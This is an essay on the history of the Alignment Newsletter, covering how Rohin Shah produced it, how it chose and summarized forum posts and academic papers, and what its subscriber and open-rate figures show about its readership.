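# The Alignment Newsletter and the exchange between forum and academic alignment research

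## What the Alignment Newsletter was and which two literatures it covered

The Alignment Newsletter was an email publication about research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what their designers or users want. Rohin Shah started it in April 2018 as a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. He continued it after moving to the AI company DeepMind, until issue 173 in July 2022. Issues consisted mostly of summaries of recent work, many followed by an "opinion" giving the summarizer's own judgment. Part of the material was academic and consisted of conference papers, journal papers, and preprints, which are papers made public before or without peer review. Much of the rest came from LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers post essays without formal review and others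 comment on them. If people who write papers and people who write posts don't read each other's work, each group will repeat work the other has finished and miss objections the other has raised. Whether the newsletter prevented this is an important question because a weekly email is a simple way to do so.

### From a seminar suggestion to issue 173

Shah came to alignment from program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a description of what the program should do. According to his CHAI profile page, *Rohin Shah*, he started his PhD in 2014 and joined the center in his fourth year, after he became convinced that building safe AI was important. He recalls in the *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) that he had worked in AI safety for a year and a half by the spring of 2019, so he had about half a year of experience when he launched the newsletter.

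According to Shah's *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), the newsletter began after someone at a CHAI seminar suggested that members take turns collecting new papers and sending them round. Shah already collected and summarized papers for his own notes, so he offered to do the job for everyone. To save his colleagues more time, he added a short summary of each item and advice on who should read it in full. The emails stayed inside CHAI for a little under two months. By the fourth email, he found he could not summarize every link and began sending some without a summary. The first public issue went out on 9 April 2018, to Shah himself and one test recipient.

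At that point, Shah aimed to list the week's relevant reading for technical safety researchers and help them decide what to open. He did not plan to join two literatures. Among the benefits he listed a year later, the closest to this was that researchers would learn about areas outside their own subfield. By then he also hoped that the newsletter improved AI safety's reputation among AI researchers at large, which he had not expected at the start.

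Shah published between 105 and 127 of the newsletter's 173 issues, or 61 to 73 percent, while he was a PhD student in a university research group. In July 2020 CHAI (2020) announced that he had accepted a job at DeepMind, to begin once he finished his degree. *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021) reported on 1 January 2021 that he was working there. Issue 145 appeared on 9 April 2021. Since the newsletter was weekly, with some weeks skipped, counting back forty issues puts issue 105 at the beginning of July 2020 or earlier, when Shah was still a student. By *AN #128* the header included a note that he worked at DeepMind and wrote in a personal capacity, so he published at most 127 issues during the PhD.

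Shah kept up one issue a week for the first year and dropped to one a fortnight in the summer of 2019. He noticed only in 2021, when the third anniversary came round at issue 145 instead of 157, and he had no memory of the slower spell. He got back to a weekly schedule with help: in September 2019 CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) put the number of active summarizers at eight, all with the option of being paid. The last 28 issues took fifteen months. The audio version of issue 173, which Robert Miles recorded for the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, has the date 21 July 2022. Shah stayed at the company, and the podcast host Robert Wiblin now introduces him as head of AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

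### The forums in 2018

The AI Alignment Forum did not exist when the first issue went out. Researchers who wanted to publish without a journal could use LessWrong (a public discussion site), personal and company blogs, or the Agent Foundations Forum. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the Agent Foundations Forum to around 2015. That site was for one approach to alignment, the mathematical theory of what an ideal reasoner would be and do. The LessWrong team announced a beta version of its replacement on 10 July 2018 and launched it as the AI Alignment Forum, its present name, on 29 October. By then Shah had put out about thirty issues. A week later, *Alignment Newsletter #31* (2018) included the launch in its highlights, the opening items that Shah thought most alignment researchers should know about. He also wrote and compiled one of the introductory series of posts that accompanied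 the launch.

The LessWrong team's beta rules, in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018), restricted who could write on the Forum but not the content of their posts. A few administrators invited members, and only members could post or comment there. Each post also appeared on LessWrong, where anybody could comment, and an administrator could promote a good outside comment to the Forum. No referee read a post before it was published.

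That made the forums fast. Many posts arrived on the day of the beta announcement, because participants in a summer program run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, had spent the day writing up their ideas. Several readers complained in the comments that so many posts at once were hard to digest. A similar writing day the year before had produced only about two. The volume stayed high after the announcement. According to *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments by the Forum's third birthday. That is roughly thirteen posts a week, not counting those that appeared only on LessWrong.

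The Forum's builders thought that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but they expected a website to bring faster and more thorough criticism. Others have since returned to the journal format, and *An Alignment Journal* announces a philanthropically funded one with an editorial board of alignment researchers. The journal's advisory board includes Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, whose biography there links to both a Google Scholar profile and an Alignment Forum profile. Some people belonged to both the academic and forum communities, which matters later for tracing how an idea moved between them.

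Outsiders had trouble with the language. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, gave as a core goal that new people should find it easier to start on technical alignment work, and newcomers did need the help. Among the recent posts in MIRI's *October 2018 Newsletter* (2018) is one with the title "EDT Solves 5-and-10 With Conditional Oracles". To get past the title a reader has to know three things:

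- EDT is evidential decision theory, the rule of choosing whichever action would be the best news about the outcome.
- "5-and-10" is a puzzle about an agent that can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and, by reasoning about its own program, talks itself into taking the five.
- An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do.

None of this is especially hard, but a machine learning researcher who had never visited the forums would have had no reason to know it. Other titles on the same list, such as "(A → B) → A", give even fewer clues about their subject.

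Posts were also hard for outsiders to find, and papers seem to have rarely cited them, though the evidence for this is indirect. When Shah recommended his public spreadsheet of summaries as a search tool, he said it was most useful for ideas from outside academia, since Google Scholar already worked for academic ones. His remark was only about search, and researchers can still cite an unindexed post if they find it some other way. A comment under the beta announcement points in the same direction. One researcher wanted better support for mathematical notation because some of the essays would end up in "actual papers", and copying the formulas out one at a time would be tedious. That researcher treated the post as a draft of the paper, so a reader who waited for the paper would get the idea late.

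### Academic papers in 2018

Academic work had the opposite strengths. Referees read conference and journal papers before publication. Google Scholar indexes papers and preprints and records who cites them, so anyone with the right search term could find an academic idea and the later work that cited it. But the papers often left out the reason an alignment researcher might care about them, which was the long-term risks of advanced AI, especially existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects).

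Shah's own research is an example. In his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, a robot arrives in a place where a person has been living or working for a while. It sees only the current state of the place, and from that it has to infer the person's reward function, a score for how good each outcome is. It can do this because people have already arranged the place to suit themselves. If nothing in a busy kitchen is broken, the people who use it have presumably taken care not to break things. This kind of inference is good at identifying what the robot should leave alone, which people are likely to forget to mention when they give instructions. The abstract describes the work as a step towards AI systems that do what people intend, and doesn't mention long-term risk.

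The popular version is milder still. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) opens with the wish for household robots that do the chores, and the danger it describes there is a robot that breaks things while it cleans. Shah sounded quite different when he spoke to people who already knew the arguments about AI risk. In *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, a talk he gave in the sixth year of his PhD, he said that AI systems smarter than people could become the dominant force on the planet, and compared humanity's prospects to those of gorillas, whose habitats people have taken over. He said that there was no sound technical reason yet to expect powerful AI to be beneficial, and that alignment research was the attempt to create one.

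One author doesn't represent a whole literature, and some academic papers did discuss long-term risk openly. But the example shows that an author may care about long-term risk even if the paper doesn't mention it. Shah wrote for more than one audience. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019) records that he explained the paper behind this work twice, once on the blog of Berkeley's AI researchers and once on the Alignment Forum.

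Much of the academic work in the newsletter was not written with alignment in mind. Issue 83, for instance, takes its title from ReMixMatch, a method for training image classifiers with few labeled examples. Its developers had no reason to discuss existential risk, so if the method mattered for alignment, whoever summarized it had to explain why.

### What a two-way exchange would require

The claim that ideas moved in both directions through the newsletter makes sense only if its issues contained work from both the forums and academia, people in both communities read those issues, and later work shows some effect.

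The issue titles in Shah's index of the series, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), show that it covered both forum posts and academic research. Issue 127 is about Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment that Scott Garrabrant of MIRI published as a series of forum posts. Issue 77 is about double descent, a finding from mainstream machine learning that a model's errors on new data can fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows. But covering both literatures does not connect them. To do that, a summary of a forum post has to supply the definitions a machine learning researcher needs to follow it, and a summary of a paper has to explain to forum readers how it is relevant to alignment. The titles don't show whether the summaries did this, so one has to read the issues.

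Shah wrote mainly for technical safety researchers and used jargon without explaining it, but he tried to make his explanations accessible to people in "traditional AI" as well as to people at MIRI. The mailing list had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*, but almost all of them could have been people who already read the forums, so it is unclear whether he reached both groups.

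The newsletter could also add more by taking forum ideas to academics than by taking academic work to forum readers. Forum readers could already find academic work through Google Scholar, so Shah mostly saved them time. Academics had no comparable tool for finding forum work, and might not have known there was any to look for, but they also had the least reason to subscribe. Even plentiful evidence that forum readers learned about machine learning papers from the newsletter would show only that it worked in the easier direction.

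The newsletter's effects are the hardest to show. To count as an effect, a paper that uses a forum idea, or a post that builds on a paper, has to come after the issue that covered that idea or paper, and even then the author may have got the idea elsewhere. A citation of the newsletter, an acknowledgment, or a phrase that appears in Shah's summary but not in the original would be good evidence. Without such evidence, there are too many other ways the idea could have spread. Shah estimated in 2019 that even if most technical, strategy and policy researchers in AI safety had subscribed, they would account for only 100 to 200 people. Many of them knew one another, and some, like Shah, wrote both papers and posts, so an idea can get from a forum to a conference paper through a conversation.

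## How an issue was made: the editor's own account

Shah treated the weekly email as a by-product. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* he asked readers to think of him as the person who maintains "a giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers" and sends out a weekly list of the changes to it. He had set up a private version before the first public issue, to replace a Google Doc that listed his own reading. Shah is also the main source on how the newsletter worked, and his accounts are good evidence of his routine and intentions but weaker evidence of what readers got from it.

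### Finding and choosing items

In the first year Shah found material through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a website for sorting through new preprints on arXiv, where most machine learning preprints appear. Arxiv Sanity was his main source of academic work, but by April 2019 it had almost stopped working for him, and he didn't know why. Twitter had got worse too, and he suspected that it now favored controversial non-academic material. He asked readers for other methods. One suggested making a Twitter list of relevant people and reading it in date order. Another, commenting on the EA Forum's copy of the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, pointed out that Google Scholar recommends new papers on its homepage.

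Forum posts were easier to find because they appeared on two linked sites, and the launch of the Alignment Forum had added a lot to what Shah wanted to cover. At the same time, his main way of finding academic work failed. The issues would therefore favor forum work unless he compensated. His fallback was to summarize academic papers that interested him even if they weren't recent.

Shah thought he could decide in about five minutes whether an item belonged in the newsletter, and be right most of the time. Reading and summarizing it took much longer. By the spring of 2021 he could describe what he looked for: something conceptually new that the newsletter hadn't already covered, decent evidence that it was true, useful or worth considering, and some plausible way it might help an alignment researcher. Novelty mattered enough that he said he usually wouldn't send out a replication of an earlier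 result.

Shah tried to cover almost every good paper or post that was directly about alignment. For work that was only relevant to alignment, he relied on quick intuitive judgments and accepted that many good articles would never get in. This standard was harder for academic work to meet than for forum work, because nearly everything on the Alignment Forum is about alignment by design, while most machine learning papers are at best relevant to it. But he also often skipped good forum posts on agent foundations because he found them hard to understand.

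Highlights were meant for most alignment researchers, so a very good paper could be left out. Shah's example is a paper full of practical tips for training systems on human feedback. It might have a large effect on the world, but many alignment researchers don't train systems that way and wouldn't read it.

### From spreadsheet to inbox

Each item had an entry in the spreadsheet, and a script that Shah wrote turned the new entries into an email. The script stopped with an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary, or if the summarizer's name was unrecognized. When Richard Ngo volunteered as the first additional summarizer in September 2018, Shah only had to add a "Summarizer" column and change a few lines of code. Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterward to cover robustness and uncertainty. Shah later added a tag that he could type into a summary to have the script find and link to an earlier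 entry.

The email opened with the highlights, followed by technical alignment work, "Other progress in AI" and news. Shah grouped the technical alignment work by topic, regardless of where it had appeared, so a robotics paper could sit directly below a forum post. Sending the draft out for proofreading, fixing the typos and updating the database took about half an hour. Shah cross-posted each issue to LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Twitter, and Xiaohu Zhu translated issues into Mandarin. In 2019 Shah complained that the email was "a giant wall of text", and it got a new design in March 2020.

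### Two kinds of summary

Shah put things the authors would agree with in the summary and his own beliefs in the opinion. The summary was still not quite neutral, because he usually left out claims he thought were wrong. If such a claim was central to the article, he kept it and usually disputed it in the opinion.

By 2021 Shah was dividing his summaries into advertisements and explanations. An advertisement states the problem and the results, so that readers can decide whether to open the article. An explanation also gives the key insight that made the results possible, with examples and definitions of jargon, so that readers can learn the idea without opening the article. Shah began with advertisements, but within a year he wanted his longer summaries of papers to be more useful than the papers' abstracts, introductions and conclusions. He kept moving toward explanations, and gave some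 topics, such as Cartesian frames, their own issue. The average summary got longer, and he covered fewer articles per issue.

Shah gave up some breadth to make this change, but it made the newsletter better suited to readers from the other community, since an advertisement is useful only to someone who can already read the original.

### Issue 102

Issue 102, listed in Shah's index as "Meta learning by GPT-3, and a list of full proposals for AI alignment", had a large item from each literature. The first was a 2020 paper by the company OpenAI describing its language model GPT-3, and the second was a forum post listing the proposals. Shah posted drafts of both summaries as comments on LessWrong. He may have changed the wording before he sent the issue, but the drafts show how he approached each kind of work.

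Both drafts also contain Shah's raw linking tags, which the script had not yet turned into links. The GPT-3 draft has doubled quotation marks too, which often appear when someone copies text out of a spreadsheet cell. He seems to have written the entries in the spreadsheet first and then pasted them into the comment box.

In the GPT-3 draft, Shah started with the model's size. The largest version had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about ten times as many as any earlier language model. He then explained the paper's main subject, few-shot learning, in which the user shows the model a few examples of a new task and the model attempts it without further training. In one demonstration, the prompt defines an invented verb, "to farduddle", as jumping up and down really fast, and GPT-3 writes a sentence about a little sister who gets excited and starts doing "crazy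 farduddles".

Shah also reported that arithmetic improved with model size. The six smallest models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, got less than 20 percent on two-digit addition. The next, with 13 billion, got more than half right. The largest got every two-digit addition right and scored above 80 percent on three-digit addition and subtraction. The developers had searched the training data for their test problems and found very few, which suggested to Shah that the model had learned to add, not just memorized the answers.

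Readers can follow all of this without an interest in alignment. Shah made the connection in his written opinion, where he said the results gave some support to concerns about inner alignment, the question of whether the model that training produces will pursue the goals its designers intended. Those concerns assume that a neural network can learn to optimize for something without being programmed to. He thought GPT-3 was evidence that networks learn to reason in a general way, but not that they search for ways to reach a goal of their own. He also wondered why the model should need fifty examples of addition to identify the task as addition.

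The forum post assesses eleven complete proposals for building powerful, beneficial AI with current techniques, and Shah turned its four criteria into questions:

- Outer alignment: would a system that did as well as possible on the training objective be aligned with us?
- Inner alignment: will the system that training really produces be aligned with us?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead use this method and keep some of the lead?
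- Performance competitiveness: will the finished system be good compared with other systems?

He then sorted the proposals. Seven combine a recursive technique for outer alignment with a technique for robustness, and two use a non-recursive technique. In another, Microscope AI, people would look inside a trained model to learn what it had discovered but never let it act in the world. In STEM AI, developers would keep a system in a sandbox where it did science and engineering and learned little about humans.

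A machine learning researcher could have followed the four questions and the last two proposals, but the other nine would have been harder. Shah linked the components of the seven recursive proposals, such as debate, amplification and relaxed adversarial training, to earlier newsletter entries instead of defining them. Regular readers had already seen the definitions, but a newcomer had to follow half a dozen links to find them. The GPT-3 draft has a worked example and test scores, and a forum reader who knew little machine learning could learn the main result from it directly. Some of the difference comes from the material, since the post covers eleven proposals on four criteria, or 44 assessments, and Shah said he hadn't done it justice. Still, an outsider could follow the draft about the paper more easily than the draft about the post.

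### Opinions and the editor's own view

Shah called opinions "probably the key feature of the newsletter". He thought many papers and posts were written more to impress than to inform, and that even the honest ones were biased, because people write up ideas they already believe are important. An opinion from a researcher who hadn't done the work could help readers judge how important the work was. He also thought opinions helped explain the success of two other newsletters, *Import AI* and *ChinAI*. The readers who answered his 2021 survey rated the ordinary summaries somewhat higher than the opinions, though they liked both.

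He couldn't offer a fresh perspective on his own research, and he said in 2019 that he saw no easy solution to this. When he summarized one of his own papers in spring 2021, he gave no opinion and told readers that he was an author.

In the newsletter's first year, Shah was still forming the view of alignment that his opinions depended on. He recalled that everything felt confusing at the time and his views changed every couple of months. They settled soon after the first anniversary, and from then on he chose articles partly for how well they fitted his understanding of the problem. He said so in 2021 and warned that the newsletter had become a worse overview of the field. He thought other researchers would probably have picked quite different articles, especially academic ones. The academic work that forum readers saw in the newsletter therefore reflected one researcher's interests.

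In August 2019, Shah described a related problem in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2019). He wrote that as his own beliefs developed, he had become worse at reading other people's posts from their point of view. He said he would do worse than before on an Ideological Turing Test, in which a person tries to state an opponent's position so well that nobody can tell they don't hold it. This affected the summaries as well as the opinions, because a summary was supposed to contain what the authors would agree with. He hoped more writers would bring a wider range of views.

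### The rule against strong criticism

From the start Shah avoided strong criticism of any particular piece of research, mainly because his criticisms were often too harsh or rested on a misunderstanding. When he had a negative impression of a paper or research agenda, he thought there was about a 90 percent chance that he would think better of it after talking to the authors. He expected the same to be true of any summarizer, because authors know more than they write down about why their approach might work. He also didn't want to alienate people. Since the newsletter probably shaped the views of many people who thought about AI safety, he wanted to leave room for positions he disagreed with and not attack a strawman of them.

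The harsher comments went into a separate version for CHAI. The script produced both versions from the same spreadsheet and removed the strong critiques from the public one. Shah also expressed stronger disagreements on the Alignment Forum, by email and in person.

He conceded that this had drawbacks. If he didn't say everything he believed, he was more likely to give readers a wrong impression. Disagreement is also one of the main ways a field makes progress, although he thought this could happen elsewhere. And a newsletter with arguments in it would be more fun to read, so he was probably losing subscribers.

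This rule is in some tension with his case for opinions. Shah valued an outsider's opinion because authors overrate their own work, yet he held back his negative opinions because authors understand their work better than outsiders do. Both can be true, but the 90 percent figure doesn't show which effect is larger. It is Shah's prediction about himself, and he gave no count of cases. Talking with the authors might correct a critic's misunderstanding, or it might just expose the critic to the people with the most reason to be persuasive. It is also harder to be severe about someone's work after a friendly talk with them.

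The rule left some readers less informed than others. A researcher at CHAI saw the objections, and an active forum member might find them in a comment thread. An academic who knew the field only through the email would see mild opinions and no sign of how strongly people in the field disagreed. That reader also could not tell why a paper was missing, since Shah might have thought it weak or too specialized, or might never have come across it.

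### Information cascades

In 2019, Shah saw a risk that the newsletter would cause an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it and then count one another's agreement as further evidence. He thought nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so they might all pick up the same belief from it and become far too confident in that belief. Apart from the time the newsletter took, this was the only possible harm he thought worth discussing.

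He wasn't very worried, for two reasons. First, each issue contained so much that some readers would always forget any given idea, so it was unlikely to spread widely. Only big ideas that came up repeatedly could cause a cascade. His best example was his own opposition to the way of thinking about AI safety associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that way of thinking was still common among researchers. Second, he would have been surprised if established researchers adopted a big idea only because other researchers believed it, though they might give other researchers' beliefs too much weight.

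If the first reason is right, it also limits the good the newsletter could do, because readers who forget most of an issue won't carry many individual ideas from one community to the other. The example is fairly good evidence that a year of Shah's opinions had not persuaded the field, but it is one case, and he was relying on his own impression of what researchers believed.

A commenter on the retrospective agreed that the risk of cascades was very low, arguing that readers could see that the opinion was Shah's and not the authors', which discourages uncritical agreement, and that people in this field were unusually alert to cascades. Shah replied that journalism also separates the reporter from the subject, yet people still believe what they read in the news. He worried about researchers who weren't critical enough because they worked in a different area from the one he was describing. He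 eventually agreed that cascades weren't a major risk, but he wasn't sure that the safeguards were enough.

The same commenter suggested having more people write summaries and opinions. Two contributors with different opinions on the same paper would probably stop a cascade about that paper. Shah recruited more writers a few months later, but by 2021 most of them had stopped writing. He was also covering fewer articles at greater length and choosing them partly because they fitted his views. These changes made it more likely that the same big ideas would keep coming up, which was the case he had worried about.

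In another exchange, under the EA Forum copy, a commenter thought that the newsletter was becoming a major clearinghouse for academic alignment research and might amplify something that should have been kept quiet. Shah replied that the newsletter covered only public documents. He agreed that it amplified ideas strongly among AI safety researchers, but thought the effect was much weaker for everybody else. He therefore expected the newsletter to be better at bringing ideas to alignment researchers than at taking their ideas to other people.

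### Letting authors correct the draft

Readers rarely told Shah when he had made a mistake. In the first year he got a comment on the newsletter's content about once every three or four weeks, not counting those from one colleague at CHAI. In his index of the series on LessWrong, 34 of the first 52 issues have no comments. He couldn't tell whether readers were quiet because they agreed with him, weren't reading closely, or had no convenient place to reply.

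One reader of the retrospective offered three explanations. Email subscribers wouldn't see a comment on the forum, forum readers might not care about the particular paper, and because Shah avoided strong negative opinions, there was rarely anything that urgently needed correcting. The reader also said they would be more inclined to comment if they could correct a summary before it went out. Shah said this made sense and that he would think about how to do it. He later left comments headed "Planned summary for the Alignment Newsletter" under forum posts, apparently as a result.

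The editor left a draft summary and opinion under the post in which Riedel and Deibel introduced their TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, a catalog of research on the safety of transformative AI. In the summary, a two-sentence advertisement, he said that the database was meant to be complete only for safety-motivated papers from 2016 to 2020 by organizations with a significant safety focus, and that he would skip the accompanying analysis. In the opinion, he said he liked the project and recommended it to anyone who wanted a sense of the people and organizations in the field. Someone, presumably Riedel or Deibel, replied, "Looks fine, thanks."

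In the draft about the eleven proposals, Shah mistakenly wrote "outer amplification" instead of "outer alignment", and he fixed it after a commenter asked about it. The slip was small, but amplification and alignment are both technical terms in that summary, so a newcomer could easily have taken "outer amplification" for another technical term.

Forum authors found Shah's drafts in the comments under their own posts, but academic authors had no equally visible way to make corrections. A paper has no comment section unless somebody posts about it on a forum, and its authors may never look there. Shah's GPT-3 draft was on LessWrong, where forum readers could check it, but the researchers at OpenAI had no particular reason to see it. The reader who wanted to correct summaries in advance had also suggested that Shah create a forum post for each important paper, but Shah doubted that anybody else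 would comment. He said in 2021 that he often gave authors a chance to comment on both the summary and the opinion, and that they were usually happy apart from a few specific complaints. He didn't distinguish between forum and academic authors, so he may have written privately to some academics, who were less familiar with the newsletter and would otherwise have had less chance to correct it.

### Hours and helpers

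Shah spent about 15 hours on each issue in the first year. Once Ngo and Hendrycks joined, they together added two to five hours per issue. Publishing took only half an hour, so nearly all of the work was reading and writing. Shah estimated his total for the year at 700 to 800 hours, which fits 52 issues at 15 hours each.

The editor would have spent some of his newsletter time reading papers anyway. At first the newsletter took him four or five extra hours a week. As he became less keen to read large numbers of papers, this rose to eight or ten, and the total for the year was between 300 and 400 extra hours. He spent about as much time on two of his research projects combined, including the papers, blog posts and talks. One of those projects, on inferring preferences from the state of the world, later gave his dissertation its title. He thought the newsletter was probably worth the time,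 but that there was a real chance it was not, because he didn't know what researchers got out of it.

When a commenter suggested that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job, Shah replied that the newsletter would then be about twice as long and people wouldn't read most of it. He thought a full-time researcher like him should do more research before trying to summarize everything.

By August 2019, when the newsletter was fortnightly, he had a backlog of more than 100 articles that he would probably have wanted to send. Other work seemed more important to him, and he was learning less from reading papers than he had at the start. He called for contributors who would write at least 20 summaries, four of them in the first month, or who had deep expertise in a neglected topic such as formal verification and would cover it for at least six months. Applicants had to submit a sample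 summary and opinion. The suggested articles included both academic papers and forum posts, so a new summarizer could come from either academia or the forums.

Shah took on six more people. Georg Arndt became the publisher, as CHAI reported that September, and Sawyer Bernath later helped with publishing and organization. The contributors were easier to train than Shah had expected, and most of them wrote a fair number of good summaries. But by April 2021, more than half of the nine other people who could in theory contribute had stopped writing, the rest wrote only occasionally, and Shah was again producing most of the content.

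He considered the program a success but decided not to continue it. It had brought back the weekly schedule and reduced his hours. But he would have had to keep finding new people, and by then he was writing a newsletter about his own views, which needed fewer contributors. The newsletter therefore depended on his having the time and energy to write it. After a long gap before issue 172, he apologized to readers and admitted that he had been "a bit tired of writing it".

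## Who read it: mailing-list figures and reader surveys

By April 2019 the newsletter had 889 email subscribers. Shah thought AI safety researchers made up at most a quarter of them, and he didn't know who the rest were. Any academics among the rest who never visited the forums mattered most for a two-way exchange, because they had no other easy way to find forum work. But the list also included students, people who followed AI risk out of curiosity, and people who no longer opened the emails, so the subscriber count alone doesn't show whether academics read the newsletter.

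### How the list grew

The list began with two addresses, Shah's own and his test recipient's. In most weeks of the first year, between 0 and 25 people joined. The *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* lists seven weeks in which more than 25 did, and Shah could suggest a cause for six of them:

| Issues | Subscribers | Gain | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 to 141 | 139 | Announcement of the newsletter |
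| 3 to 4 | 148 to 238 | 90 | Probably still the announcement |
| 14 to 15 | 328 to 405 | 77 | Unknown |
| 16 to 17 | 412 to 524 | 112 | Tweet by Miles Brundage about his favorite newsletters |
| 17 to 18 | 524 to 553 | 29 | Post on the blog Slate Star Codex; LessWrong featured issue 13 |
| 18 to 19 | 553 to 590 | 37 | After-effects of the previous two weeks |
| 30 to 31 | 653 to 689 | 36 | Blog post by Rosie Campbell about her favorite newsletters |

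The newsletter gained 887 subscribers in its first year, 520 of them (59 percent) in these seven weeks. It gained about eight a week during the rest of the year.

Shah announced the newsletter on LessWrong, so many of the 229 people who joined around the launch were probably forum readers already. The same is probably true of those who came through issue 13 or Slate Star Codex, which shared many readers with LessWrong. Brundage is an AI policy researcher, and his followers are more likely to have included AI researchers who didn't use the forums. His one tweet brought in almost as many people as the announcement did in its first week, but it is unknown how many of them already read LessWrong.

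Shah did no publicity for the newsletter in its first three years beyond the initial announcement. He thought it was technical and "insider-y", in that it assumed readers knew the basic arguments about AI safety, and he doubted that publicity would attract people with that background. A few readers had told him it was reasonably easy to follow, so he wondered if he was giving this concern too much weight. In 2019 he asked readers whether he should promote the newsletter to AI researchers.

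The list kept growing by word of mouth and reached 2,443 subscribers in April 2021, a gain of about 15 people a week over two years. CHAI (2020) put it at over 1,700 in a progress report dated 30 September 2020. If that figure was current, growth more than doubled over the next six months, from 10 or 12 people a week to about 25. But CHAI may have used an older number. In the same sentence, it credits Shah with more than 100 issues, a total he had already passed by about the end of May.

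Growth slowed after April 2021. The EA Forum (2022) page on the newsletter listed over 2,600 subscribers for December 2021, which implies between four and eight new subscribers a week. Later edits changed the date to March 2022 and then to May 2022 but kept the same number. The editors may have updated the month without checking the count, or the list may have stopped growing, since Shah sent no issues between late January and early July 2022 and people had little reason to sign up.

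### Opens and clicks

Opens are a better measure of readership than subscriptions, which people can forget about. In April 2019, just over 50 percent of subscribers opened a typical issue, and 10 to 15 percent clicked a link in it. Shah understood these rates to be very high for a mailing list. He added that the comparison might be unfair, because online shops do well by sending many emails even if few people open each one. By April 2021, the open rate had fallen to about 39 percent and the click-through rate to about 4 percent.

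Because the list had nearly tripled, the number of people opening each issue still rose, from about 450 to about 950. The number of subscribers who followed a link in a typical issue did not rise, going from between 89 and 133 in 2019 to about 98 in 2021. Among people who opened an issue, the share who clicked a link fell from 20 or 30 percent to about 10 percent.

In 2019 Shah explained the falling rates mainly by the most interested people having subscribed first. He also considered whether subscribers were getting bored without unsubscribing. The rates had been fairly stable for some months, which suggested that they weren't. But he noted that older subscribers might be drifting off while people who joined by word of mouth, who could be keener than those who came from a tweet, kept the average up. He could have tested this with data on individual subscribers, but wrote that he didn't care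 enough.

By 2021 he had several more explanations. People's interests change, and some subscribers filter emails or close them at once. New subscribers are probably the most likely to open an issue, and he had done nothing to attract more. His summaries explained more than they used to, so readers had less need of the original, and he covered fewer items, so each issue had fewer chances to interest someone. The changes to the summaries fit the figures well, because clicks among people who had opened the email fell most steeply. They explain the fall in opens less well, but ordinary attrition seems enough to account for that.

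At the start of the pandemic, open rates alternated between less than 20 percent and more than 40 percent. Shah had no idea why. There is no obvious reason for half the readers to skip every other issue, so the swings more likely came from how the emails were delivered or counted, and the rates may be less exact than they look.

For the exchange of ideas, clicks matter as much as opens. Only about a hundred people an issue clicked through from the email to an original paper or post. Everyone else had only the newsletter's text, unless they looked up the work separately. Shah included links without summaries in the early issues but stopped because nobody seemed to click on them. An academic reader who learned about a forum idea from the email therefore probably learned it from Shah's explanation.

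### A random sample of 25 subscribers

In 2019 Shah drew 25 names at random from the list and tried to find out who they were. He had met eight of them and had heard of two more. He sorted the 25 into rough categories:

- researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk: 6
- people he could not easily find: 5
- members of the existential-risk community: 4
- students: 3
- people interested in AI and existential risk: 3
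- AI researchers sympathetic to concerns about existential risk: 2
- people involved with AI startups: 2

What struck him most was how hard it was to tell why anyone he didn't already know had subscribed.

The six researchers with no obvious interest and the two sympathetic AI researchers are the closest thing to a count of academic readers. They make up 32 percent of the sample, but with only 25 people, the standard error is about 9 points and the 95 percent confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) is 17 to 52 percent. On a list of 889, that is about 150 to 460 people. For the six researchers alone, the interval is 11 to 43 percent, or roughly 100 to 390 people.

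The categories add further uncertainty. Shah didn't say what the six researchers worked on or whether they were at universities. They may also have cared about existential risk without showing it publicly. Shah himself cared a great deal about it and wrote academic abstracts that didn't mention it. But some of the students, and some of the five people he couldn't find, may have been doing academic research. If all five were academic researchers, the count would rise from 8 to 13, just over half the sample.

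Even so, the sample is fairly good evidence that not all subscribers were forum regulars. If 10 percent of subscribers had been researchers with no visible interest in existential risk, a random sample of 25 would have included six or more of them only about 3 percent of the time. The sample does not show whether these researchers opened the emails.

One commenter on the retrospective tried to account for the whole list without them, starting from the annual survey of effective altruists, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. About 2,500 people answered the survey each year. The commenter guessed that they made up between 10 and 70 percent of the movement, and so estimated that it had about 10,000 members. About 16 percent of respondents considered AI risk a top priority. If half of those were thinking of a career in the field, that would be about 1,000 people,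 close to the number of subscribers.

Shah found this roughly plausible but said that, from his own experience, he would have estimated that 100 to 200 people were trying to enter the field. The match is also weaker than it looks, because the same calculation gives anything from about 290 to 2,000 people across the guessed range of 10 to 70 percent. It also leaves out the six researchers and the two people at startups, who together made up almost a third of the sample.

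### Podcast, translation and forum copies

The subscriber figures leave out people who got the newsletter in other ways. On Shah's podcast, Robert Miles, who also makes videos about AI safety, read out each issue in full, which took about 15 minutes. The podcast has 100 episodes and 18 followers on Podbean, but Podbean is one of many apps that carry it, so the total audience could be many times larger. At least one commenter on the retrospective mentioned listening to issues as well as reading them.

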